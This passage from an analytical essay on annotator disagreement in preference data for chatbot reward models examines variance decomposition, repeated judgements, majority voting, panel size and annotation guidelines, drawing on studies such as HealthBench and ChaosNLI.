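Other comparisons suggest that format matters most when the options are close. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), the argument that scored higher when rated separately also won the direct comparison in 75 percent of pairs, and in 84 percent of pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5.

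*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) offers a likely reason why formats give different results. Annotators who ranked two responses side by side tended to explain their choice by the differences between them, such as that one seemed dull or slightly unnatural. Someone who reads the same response alone may not notice that it is dull.

### Whether a wavering choice is worth learning

Defenders of ordinary reward models can accept most of this evidence. If someone chooses A over B 75 percent of the time, they have a weak preference for A, which a reward model can represent with a score gap of about 1.1. The other 25 percent of choices need not be mistakes, since the person may care more about brevity on some days than on others. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to understand constructed preferences, and that training on them can be defensible.

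They make exceptions for non-attitudes and for choices that depend on something the model should not learn, such as the order in which the responses appeared. Non-attitudes do limited harm if they are random, because they weaken the overall preference but can't reverse it. If 70 percent of the labels come from people who choose A 80 percent of the time, and the other 30 percent are coin flips, A's overall share is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71 percent.

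The harm is greater if people without a preference all rely on the same cue. Suppose B is longer, and the 30 percent with no view always choose the longer response. A's share falls to 56 percent. If the people with a real preference had favoured A only 70 percent of the time, its share would fall to 49 percent and B would look better. Developers can cancel out a bias towards the first response by shuffling the order, but this does not correct a bias towards longer responses.

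Repeating questions is a cheap way to check whether annotators are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. But developers could not use repeats to detect someone who always chooses the longer response, because that person would answer consistently. To find out whether length drives the choice, they would have to cut the padding from the longer response and see whether the annotator still prefers it.

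## How much of the disagreement comes from each source

The three views predict different results when people judge the same responses twice. If most disagreement comes from slips and close calls, annotators should contradict their own earlier labels about as often as they contradict one another's. If it comes from values or taste, they should repeat their own choices and still disagree with one another. If they had no preference, their answers should change too, and many should declare a tie when they can. Researchers can test these predictions by splitting the variation in ratings into parts.

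### The four parts of a rating

Statisticians write a rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item + leniency + personal reaction + occasion.

The item part of a rating is how far the response's average rating across all annotators is above or below the overall average. Leniency is an annotator's tendency to rate everything high or low. The personal reaction is how much more or less an annotator likes a given response than the item and leniency parts predict. The occasion part is whatever changes when the same person rates the same response again. If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings. The item part is the same for every annotator, so disagreement comes from the other three.

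Doctors' decisions vary in the same ways. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer and now sends every farmer with chest pain for a heart scan, which is a stable personal reaction. It is occasion noise if the same doctor attributes a patient's pain to a muscle strain because the clinic is running late.

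In the invented example below, Ana and Ben rate four responses, P to S, from 1 to 5. The table shows their first round and two possible second rounds.

| | P | Q | R | S | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, first round | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Ben, first round | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Ana, second round, stable reactions | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Ben, second round, stable reactions | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
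| Ana, second round, occasion noise | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Ben, second round, occasion noise | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

The first round is enough to estimate the item and leniency parts. The responses average 4, 3, 3 and 2, and Ana rates half a point above the overall average while Ben rates half a point below it. Adding Ana's half point to P's average of 4 gives an expected rating of 4.5, but she gives it a 5, which leaves half a point unexplained. Every other rating is also half a point above or below its expected value.

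Nobody can tell from the first round whether Ana especially likes P or was just in a good mood when she read it. A researcher can separate these explanations by multiplying each leftover from the first round by the same person's leftover for the same response in the second, then averaging the products. The average is 0.25, the entire variance of the leftovers, if reactions are stable, and zero if the leftovers are occasion noise. Adding more annotators to the first round would not help, because their leftovers would be just as ambiguous.

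If Ana rates long responses highly across many prompts, one round of ratings is enough to reveal that taste. Only a second round, in which she rates the same responses again, can separate her lasting reaction to one particular response from occasion noise, meaning variation in her ratings from one occasion to the next.

The calculation is simpler for A-or-B labels. Leniency drops out, because someone who scores everything a point higher still prefers the same response. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

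disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves = 2 × variance of p,

where p is each person's own probability of choosing A. Suppose A wins 70 percent of the votes, so two random people disagree 42 percent of the time. If everyone leans towards A with a probability of 0.7, each person also contradicts themselves 42 percent of the time, and the gap is zero. If 70 percent of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, nobody contradicts themselves, and the gap is the full 42 points. The formula assumes that people don't remember their first answer. If they do, they will look more consistent than they are.

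### Art and surgery

Researchers in other fields have collected the necessary repeat ratings. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, then rate them all again a week later. The table gives the results for the half who followed their own taste.

| Source of variance | Artworks | Faces |
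|---|---|---|
| Item | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Leniency | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Personal reaction to the item | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Differences between the two sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Remainder, mostly occasion noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Personal reactions and the remainder together make up 69 percent of the variance for artworks. The researchers could separate the two only because they ran a second session, which showed that about two-thirds of this variance was stable taste.

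Leder and colleagues asked the other half of the women to judge how much people in general would like each item. For artworks, the personal reactions shrank to 38.2 percent, the remainder grew to 31.1 percent, and the item part rose only to 17.9 percent. Setting aside their own taste made the women less consistent without making them agree much more. Annotators who have to guess what a stranger wants may have the same difficulty.

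Surgeons seem to show the opposite balance. Dlugos and colleagues summarise a survey in which American surgeons gave opinions on 19 test cases and answered again later. The results are published as ranges. On six cases, for example, 60 to 69 percent of the surgeons agreed, and on eight cases 20 to 29 percent of answers changed. If we take the middle of each range and treat each answer as a choice for or against surgery, two surgeons would disagree about 32 percent of the time, and one surgeon would reverse an earlier answer about 22 percent of the time.

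The gap is about 10 points, so roughly a third of the disagreement came from stable differences between surgeons. The rest came from surgeons changing their own answers, some perhaps for good reasons. The estimate is rough, but it differs enough from the result for artworks that we can't assume the split for chatbot responses without measuring it.

### The HealthBench decomposition

Borgohain and Mariathas estimated how much physicians and criteria each contributed to the variance in HealthBench's 60,896 pass/fail labels, which came from 186 physicians. Each label recorded whether a physician judged that a response to a prompt met one of 34 criteria. The statistical model had a term for the physician, to capture leniency, and a term for the criterion, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Physician identity accounted for 2.4 percent of the variance and the criterion for 15.8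 percent. Neither term explained the remaining 81.8 percent.

They treat this remainder as personal reactions plus occasion noise, but it also includes differences between the cases being judged. Suppose one response tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, and another doesn't. Every physician passes the first and fails the second on a criterion about emergency care. The labels vary even though the physicians agree completely, and this variation goes into the remainder because the model has no term for the case.

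Borgohain and Mariathas also report enough to separate variation within cases from variation between cases. On average, two physicians who marked the same case disagreed 22 percent of the time. With labels of 0 and 1, the squared difference between two labels is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, so the average squared difference is 0.22. Variance is half of that, or 0.11 within cases. The total variance is 0.181, so variation within cases makes up about 61 percent of it. The other 39 percent is variation between cases, including the 15.8 percent due to the criterion.

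| Source of variance | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Physician's leniency | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Differences between cases marked on the same criterion | Part of the 81.8% | About 23% |
| Personal reactions and occasion noise | Part of the 81.8% | About 58% |

More than a quarter of the published remainder is therefore not disagreement. The 39 percent is close to the kappa of 0.36 calculated earlier from the same data, as expected, because both measure how much physicians agree beyond chance.

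The 58 percent is still the largest part, and the data can't show how much of it is stable, because no physician marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas briefly report a test in which adding a term for each physician's reaction to each criterion halved the part due to the criterion. This may be because some physicians consistently read a particular criterion more strictly than their colleagues do. If so, these habits account for roughly 8 percent of the variance, three times as much as general leniency.

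To estimate occasion noise, they cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsy twice gave the same reading only 53 percent of the time, and suggest that this noise might be 20 to 40 percent of the remainder. Occasion noise can only come from the within-case part of the remainder, so it would make up 28 to 56 percent of personal reactions and occasion noise combined. The range is wide, and marking a chatbot's response may be easier or harder than reading a biopsy.

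### What predicts disagreement between physicians

Physicians disagreed most about responses of middling quality. They split on 38.5 percent of cases in the lowest quality group, where fewer than half of the verdicts were passes, but on only 1.9 percent of cases in the group where more than 94 percent were passes. Part of this pattern is unavoidable because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the same verdicts that define disagreement, and a response can't have a pass rate near 50 percent unless some verdicts differ. The pattern was still present, but much weaker, when they left each case's own verdicts out of the quality measure.

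Almost nothing else the researchers tried predicted which cases would split the physicians. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 300 pairs of medical specialties differed significantly. Physicians also disagreed as much on cases in their own apparent specialty as on others. However, the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had marked, so they could easily have missed an effect.

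Text features were little better at predicting which cases would be disputed. A model that used features such as response length and the wording of the criterion ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model that used numerical summaries of the full text did so 48.5 percent of the time. These results rule out some simple explanations, but they are also what one would expect if much of the disagreement were occasion noise, which no feature of the text can predict.

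The most useful finding is about missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted prompts by whether they involved uncertainty and, if so, whether more information could resolve it.

| Type of prompt | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Medical ambiguity that more information would not resolve | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

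Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases when context was missing, roughly double the rate of about 13% when there was no uncertainty. The odds of disagreement (disputed cases divided by undisputed ones) were 2.55 times as high, at 0.39 compared with 0.15. Recognised medical ambiguity made no detectable difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that a good response should admit that the evidence is unclear.

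If supplying the missing context cut the 28.0 percent disagreement rate to 13.2 percent, the rate across all three groups would fall from 19.2 to 13.3 percent, a reduction of nearly a third. Borgohain and Mariathas call the effect modest because the type of prompt explains only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, but that figure understates the effect.

However, nobody tested this by supplying the missing context. Prompts with missing context may differ from the others in other ways, and physicians may have marked them against different criteria. HealthBench's criteria on whether a response asks for more information had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30 percent, so physicians may have disagreed about whether the response should have asked a question rather than about how to fill in the missing context. Researchers could settle this by adding the missing details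 to a random half of such prompts. Longer contexts increased disagreement in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's experiment, which is a reason to run this test before relying on the existing result.

### Why the psychiatrists differed more in leniency

Differences in physicians' leniency account for only 2.4 percent of the variance in HealthBench, whereas the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study gave average scores that differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. The scoring format explains part of this gap, because a strict rater using a five-point scale can score every response a point lower, while strict and lenient physicians judging a pass/fail criterion give different verdicts only when a response is borderline.

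The number of raters also matters, because one unusual rater can dominate a result from three people but barely affects one from 186. Even if leniency follows a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for its variance, when estimated from three people, runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. The women in Leder and colleagues' study, who used a seven-point scale in groups of about 50, fell in between, with leniency accounting for 10 to 13 percent of the variance.

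The meaning of leniency is also uncertain. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* explains that a person who gives high ratings may find more things attractive, or may use the top of the scale more freely. Either way, HealthBench's small figure means only that few physicians were strict or generous about everything, and their standards may still have differed.

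### What a decisive study would measure

To find out how much of the disagreement over chatbot responses is stable, researchers would need many people to judge the same pairs twice. Fifty people could each judge 100 pairs, some easy and some close, then judge them again a few weeks later in a different order. Those 10,000 judgements would probably show, to within a few percentage points, how much more often people disagree with each other than with their own earlier judgements, on average.

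Measuring the gap for each comparison separately would take far more judgements. Under the guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove, reliably sorting 100 comparisons by the cause of their disagreement could take about 30,000 repeated judgements per comparison in the worst case. In their simulations, 64 or fewer were enough when the causes were easy to tell apart.

Repeats alone would not show where the disagreement comes from, because an annotator may make the same mistake twice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an annotator without medical training who twice marks as false the true claim that a lack of vitamin D can increase the risk of fractures. This annotator would probably accept a correction. The study should therefore also let annotators declare a tie and, after the second round, show them any relevant facts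 they missed.

| Source of the label | Chosen again later | Tie declared if allowed | Label changed after seeing the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually not | No | Yes |
| Consistent mistake | Yes | No | Yes |
| Value or taste | Yes | No | No |
| No preference | By chance | Often | No |

The tie option matters most for people with no preference who always pick the longer response, because without it they would look just like people who want more detail.

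The same data could show what form the stable differences take. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) examined ten datasets with about 20,000 raters. For faces, the differences could be explained by assuming that people value the same qualities but weight them differently. For artworks, 28 percent of raters leaned the opposite way from the population on figurative versus abstract art, though far fewer did so when a different group judged the same works.

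Similarly, some annotators of preference data may dislike detail, or they may just value it less than others do. If they only value it less, a developer can treat detail as good for everyone, but annotators would still disagree when one response is more detailed and the other is clearer.

No published study of chatbot responses appears to have had many people judge the same pairs twice under the same conditions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their choices, but each judged responses to their own questions, so their choices can't be compared with anyone else's. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years, but they wrote new prompts and saw new responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev had pairs of students judge the same items twice, but in two different formats, so their results mix occasion noise with the effect of the format.

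Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate how similar the two responses in each pair were. The sets of pairs partly overlapped between people, and some pairs were repeated. Two people's overall ratings of the same pair were within a point of each other 78 percent of the time. When someone rated a pair again, their overall rating never changed by more than a point. However, the raters weren't asked which response was better.

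The closest matches come from research on who should receive a donated kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), fewer than 50 people were given the same choices in ten sessions over two weeks, and they changed about 10 to 18 percent of their answers on controversial cases. Keswani and colleagues asked 404 people to make six choices more than once and found that individuals were least consistent on the cases where people disagreed most with one another. They did not calculate how much of the variance came from inconsistency within individuals and how much from disagreement between them, but their data would allow it for those six choices.

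## Whether more annotators help

Hiring more people to judge each comparison is the simplest response to disagreement, and developers can try it without knowing the cause. Extra annotators make a vote or an average rating more reliable, but they don't make any two people more likely to agree.

### What a larger vote settles

Suppose 55 percent of people prefer response A. A developer asks three random people and records whichever response gets at least two votes. All three choose A with probability 0.55³ = 0.166, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 = 0.408, so the developer records A only 57 percent of the time. With 101 people, a majority chooses A 84 percent of the time.

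| Share who prefer A | Majority of 3 picks A | Majority of 11 picks A | Majority of 101 picks A | Two random people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 63% | 84% | 49.5% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% | 48% |
| 70% | 78% | 92% | Over 99.9% | 42% |
| 90% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 18% |

The last column stays the same however many people vote. Extra votes also help least when annotators are almost evenly split. At a 55–45 split in favour of A, a developer would need about 270 people to record A 95 percent of the time, but preference datasets rarely have more than five votes per comparison. On the closest comparisons, a majority label from three people is barely more reliable than one person's label.

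Reported agreement can still rise when a vote replaces individual labels. Gooding and Mansoor note in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that taking the majority label from three annotators could raise agreement in OpenAI's 2020 summary data from 72 to 77 percent. If annotators who agree 72 percent of the time split in the same proportion on every comparison, one person would match the majority of three others about 78 percent of the time. Arithmetic alone could therefore explain the gain, without any annotator changing their mind.

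### The Condorcet jury theorem

The classic argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and each has the same probability of being correct, and it is above one half, then a majority is more likely to be correct as the (odd) number of voters grows. The majority's probability of being correct approaches 1, because the share of correct votes in a very large group settles near each voter's probability of being correct, which is more than half.

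The table illustrates the theorem if we read 55 percent as each person's chance of being right. A majority of 101 such people would find the correct answer 84 percent of the time. If there is no correct answer, the same arithmetic shows only that a larger panel is more likely to match the majority of the population it came from, as in an opinion poll. A poll finding that 55 percent of people like bullet points wouldn't establish that the other 45 percent are mistaken.

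*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that keeping only the majority label may be defensible when annotators give evidence about an objective fact. When they give evidence about a community's standards, it is better to keep the percentage of annotators who chose each answer, because the developer wants to know how opinion is spread.

Even when a correct answer exists, the other assumptions are hard to meet. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists them, including that each voter must pick exactly one of two options, which rules out ties. Independence is harder to secure, because annotators who never speak to one another still read the same misleading text and may have had similar training, so they can make the same mistakes.

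Suppose annotators choose the better response 70 percent of the time on four-fifths of comparisons. On the other fifth, the worse response is longer and looks more thorough, and they choose correctly only 40 percent of the time. One annotator is right 64 percent of the time overall, and a majority vote of 101 annotators is right about 80 percent of the time. Adding more annotators would not improve on that. On the misleading comparisons, voting lowers accuracy from 40 percent for one annotator to 2 percent for the majority of 101.

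Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the cost of shared errors in panels of AI judges. The formula comes from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or 2.6.

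The corresponding figures for people were higher, between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on three datasets. But Kohli counted any disagreement with the majority view of 100 people as an error, even when someone consistently held a minority view.

### How many raters a reliable average needs

For numerical ratings, the **Spearman-Brown formula** gives the reliability of an average. If r is the ICC of a single rater, the average of k raters has a reliability of

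k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

We can check the formula against ratings of mental health responses by three psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues report a single-rater ICC of 0.269 across all factors, for which the formula gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525 for the average of three raters, matching the figure they published. Solving the formula for the number of raters gives how many are needed for a reliability of 0.8, a common target.

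| Factor | One rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 18 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 16 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 10 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 11 |

Having 42 psychiatrists rate all 360 responses for boundaries would take 15,120 ratings instead of 1,080. The estimate of 42 is also rough. The ends of the published 95 percent interval for that ICC give 29 and 75 raters, and the interval understates the uncertainty from having only three psychiatrists.

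Developers who only want to rank responses may need fewer annotators. Differences in how leniently annotators rate, which were large on boundaries, lower this form of the ICC but don't change the ranking if the same panel rates every response.

Reliability here means that another panel of similar raters would give nearly the same averages. Those averages can still be wrong, and a bias that all the raters share can increase reliability.

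### An average that no expert holds

On boundaries, Rater C almost always gave a 2 where Rater A gave a 4, which averages to 3. If half of all psychiatrists scored like Rater A and half like Rater C, a panel of 42 would usually produce an average close to 3, even though no member gave that score. Jafari and colleagues object to averaging for this reason. They call it a policy choice, because strict reminders about an AI's limits may prevent overreliance but may also drive away people who have little other support.

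A chatbot will either remind users that it is an AI or leave the reminder out, so waiting for psychiatrists to agree doesn't avoid the decision. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes a role for annotators that suits this case, in which they act like a small legislature and settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. Majority rule is the usual method, and people who lose a vote have more reason to accept it if they can expect to win others.

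This defence of voting holds only if the annotators are a random or representative group and the developer accepts their authority. Three psychiatrists picked for their different backgrounds would not qualify. Voting also works badly for a permanent minority, such as people who always want the shorter response and lose every vote on it.

The reply is a better defence of voting than of averaging, because a vote on whether to include the reminder would produce a rule that some of the experts support. With an average score of 3, the developer still has to guess what rule would satisfy anyone.

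### A hundred annotators per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, provided early evidence on the effect of very large panels. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, contains 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items, most of which asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They took about two-thirds of the items from two older datasets, choosing ones on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed.

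The researchers screened for careless workers. Applicants had to pass a test of easy items, and one in ten items in the main task had a known answer. The researchers blocked anyone who scored below 75 percent on the known-answer items.

The extra labels overturned the majority on one of their items and produced an even split on another. In the first, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and annotators had to say whether she is listening to music. Three of the original five said this definitely followed, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said it might or might not be true. In the second, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the question is whether they are "falling to safety". The original vote was again three to two, and the new vote was 50 to 50.

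More annotators corrected a misleading majority in the first case and revealed an even split in the second. The majority label changed on 25 percent of the reused items from one dataset and 32 percent of those from the other. These rates are high because the researchers had picked items with narrow votes. The changed items made up about 4 and 5 percent of the full datasets.

Nie and colleagues conclude that collecting more labels and taking the majority vote can't clean such data, because the splits reflect differences in what people think. But no annotator labelled the same item twice, so the fact that a split persists doesn't show why it exists.

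### More comparisons or more votes on each

Developers usually have a fixed budget, so each extra vote on one comparison leaves one fewer for the others. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what they want to learn.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer one model's responses to another's. The variance of the estimate is

(variance between comparisons) / N + (variance between people on the same comparison) / (N × K),

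where N is the number of comparisons and K is the number of votes on each. The budget fixes N × K, so the second term never changes. The first term shrinks as N grows, which makes one vote on as many comparisons as possible the best plan.

Spreading the same number of votes over more comparisons can make the estimated win rate much more precise. If the two models are evenly matched and two annotators disagree 35 percent of the time, one vote on each of 1,000 comparisons gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, while ten votes on each of 100 comparisons give 3.0 points.

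Experiments with real labels support this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that collecting one rating per document produced more stable rankings of the systems under test than collecting two ratings for each of half as many documents. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated 15 budgets and found that spreading votes across items beat concentrating them at every budget, with a significant difference at 14. In its three datasets, a second extra vote on an item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first.

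A single vote, however, cannot show whether people disagree on that comparison. Even with ten votes, if 70 percent of annotators prefer one option, the estimate of that share can be off by about 28 points either way. To find the disputed comparisons, a developer therefore needs many votes on each one.

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained models on different numbers of ChaosNLI labels per item to test how many are needed. Training on all 100 labels worked better than training on only the majority label, and the table shows how much of that benefit the models kept with each number of labels.

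| Labels per item | Matching the spread of people's answers | Ranking items by how much people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A few votes are enough to estimate the share of the most popular answer, which matters most for the middle column. Ranking items by disagreement takes more votes because it also requires good estimates of the less popular answers. Kohli found a similar pattern in safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Because the experiment kept the set of items fixed, it doesn't show whether the money for extra votes would have been better spent on extra items.

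In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied that choice by simulating tests of two models, one of which was worse by design. The simulations used patterns of disagreement from datasets on subjects such as toxicity and chatbot safety, and each test used between 100 and 50,000 ratings in total. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to tell the models apart on at least one measure. The reliable design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item.

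Whether it was better to rate more items or to use more raters per item depended on the measure. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of this research, recommend more items for checking a model against the majority vote and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten responses per item were often too few for a reliable comparison. In both sets of simulations, adding raters also meant drawing more responses from each model, so part of the benefit may have come from measuring the models better.

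A sensible plan would be to collect one vote on most preference comparisons and many votes on a random subset. The single votes would give a precise overall average, and the subset would show how much people disagree.

### Training on disputed comparisons

Once developers know which comparisons people dispute, they may want to leave them out of training. Gooding and Mansoor tested this by training reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summary data: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set that reproduced the original range of agreement, and a random sample.

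The model trained on the full range of agreement was the most accurate on 1,267 randomly chosen test comparisons, and the model trained only on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. The poor result is unsurprising, because evenly split labels don't show which summary should score higher. In one disputed pair, 11 people preferred each summary.

Annotator agreement also affected which qualities the models learned. The researchers measured the rank correlation between each model's scores and expert ratings of other summaries, where 1 means that both put the summaries in the same order.

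| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Training on high-agreement pairs worked best for factual consistency, perhaps because people easily agree that a summary with a factual mistake is worse. Training on pairs with the full range of agreement worked better for coherence and relevance, which are harder to judge. This was a small experiment on one task, but it is a reason not to discard every comparison that divides annotators. Extra votes may be more useful for measuring how divided annotators are than for deciding which comparisons to delete.

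### Who is in the pool

A larger pool of annotators gives a more precise estimate of what people like those annotators prefer. Suppose half of a chatbot's users belong to a group in which 80 percent prefer response A, and half to a group in which 30 percent do. Across all users, 55 percent prefer A. If nine in ten annotators come from the second group, the expected estimate is 35 percent. Hiring a thousand annotators in the same proportions would narrow the margin of error to about three points, but the expected estimate would still be 35 percent instead of 55.

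Developers can correct for this if they know each annotator's group. With 100 annotators from the first group and 900 from the second, they could give the two groups equal weight and estimate the true 55 percent to within about four points. The correction assumes that those 100 people are typical of their group, and it is impossible if the group is missing. Removing inconsistent annotators can create a similar problem if they come disproportionately from one group.

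*Who and What?* (2026) notes that reflecting the make-up of a population requires many annotators per item, which research groups with little funding may be unable to afford. It suggests using existing data to find where annotators' backgrounds interact with the content, then spending more of the budget on those items.

A broader pool may also increase disagreement. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study all trained in the United States, and the researchers expect that adding patients, carers and community health workers would introduce more standards of judgement. The average would then represent more of the people the chatbot affects, but any two annotators would probably agree less often.

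### When several responses are acceptable

Even a large, representative pool of annotators can answer only the question they are asked. In *Hidden Consensus*, researchers in Malaysia asked people to mark each of three responses as acceptable or not, without choosing a winner. The paper illustrates why this might matter with the date of Malaysia's independence. Some people would answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaysia was formed, but a person could accept both answers.

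The final data covered 20 participants and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, with three people judging each prompt. On 79 percent of prompts, two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three judges. Training on a single winner would treat the other acceptable responses as losers. On 41 percent of prompts, two or more responses tied for the most approvals.

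The 79 percent figure mainly shows that participants were willing to accept most responses, not that they agreed about which ones. They accepted 65 percent of the responses they judged. If they had accepted 65 percent at random, two or more responses would still have won majority approval on about 80 percent of prompts. Under a stricter test, all three judges accepted at least two of the same responses on 21 percent of prompts, compared with about 18 percent expected from random acceptance. Participants probably weren't answering at random, though, because they wrote a reason for each judgement.

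The study also had no forced-choice group. The researchers inferred the winners from approvals, so they can't say how often people who accepted both responses would have disagreed if they had to pick one. A later study could give a random half of its participants the usual A-or-B question. If most of the disagreements in that half were on pairs where the other half accepted both responses, much of the recorded disagreement would come from the forced choice, and adding annotators who answer the same question would only measure it more precisely.

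## Whether better guidelines and training help

Adding annotators helps developers measure people's judgements more precisely. Developers use guidelines and training to change those judgements, so that two people who read the same responses are more likely to choose the same one. This can raise agreement, sometimes dramatically, but the labels don't always become a better guide to what makes a response good.

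### Two kinds of guideline

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between descriptive and prescriptive guidelines. Descriptive guidelines invite annotators to give their own views, so the labels work like survey responses. Prescriptive guidelines set one standard that annotators must apply even if they disagree with it. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

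Röttger and colleagues argue that most dataset creators never choose between surveying annotators' opinions and applying one standard, and end up with labels that serve neither purpose well. Anthropic's 2022 project is arguably an example. Its crowdworkers followed their own intuitions about what "helpful" meant, but Anthropic trained the reward model as if their labels reflected a single standard.

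The choice between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines also affects how a developer should interpret disagreement. Disagreement under prescriptive guidelines means that someone misapplied them or that they have a gap, and the developer can fix either problem, whereas disagreement under descriptive guidelines may be what the researcher wanted to find.

Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 online workers in Britain into three groups of 20. Every worker labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers had picked posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one.

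| Instructions | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a one-sentence definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines cut disagreement from 26 to 6 percent, on posts that had already divided people. (The kappa of 0.20 implies that about four-fifths of the first group's labels fell on one side, so chance alone would produce 67 percent agreement.)

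The result may not carry over fully to preference labels, because a yes-or-no question about a post of at most 140 characters is much simpler than comparing two long responses that differ in several ways. Even guidelines for social media posts can be very long. In 2021, a whistleblower released 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators. Röttger and colleagues accept that no guideline can cover every case, and that annotators will use their own judgement in the rest.

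### Who makes the choice

The agreement in the group given detailed guidelines came from a decision that someone else had made when writing those guidelines. The researchers had asked this group to disregard their feelings about the posts, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the guidelines changed anyone's mind about what is hateful.

A developer could end the psychiatrists' dispute about whether a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI by requiring the reminder in every reply about mental health. Suppose 60 percent of psychiatrists favour the reminder and 40 percent think it does more harm than good. Without the rule, two randomly chosen psychiatrists will disagree on 48 percent of comparisons between replies that differ only in the reminder. With the rule, they only have to check which reply includes it. If each makes a mistake 2 percent of the time, they will disagree on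 about 4 percent of comparisons.

If the developer had written the opposite rule, banning the reminder, disagreement would also have been about 4 percent, so the agreement rate can't show which rule is better for users. The 40 percent who oppose the reminder still do, but the labels no longer reflect their view, and a reward model trained on those labels will learn to always prefer the response with the reminder. Whoever wrote the rule now makes that choice, and that person may not be a psychiatrist.

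Settling a disagreement with a written rule isn't necessarily bad, because a company has to decide how its chatbot will behave. Röttger and colleagues point out that people can read, challenge and reject a written rule. Critics would find it much harder to object to a preference that exists only as a tendency in 40,000 labels. But people who disagree with the rule need some way to influence it, and Röttger and colleagues warn that guideline authors may disregard minority views if they leave marginalised people out of the process.

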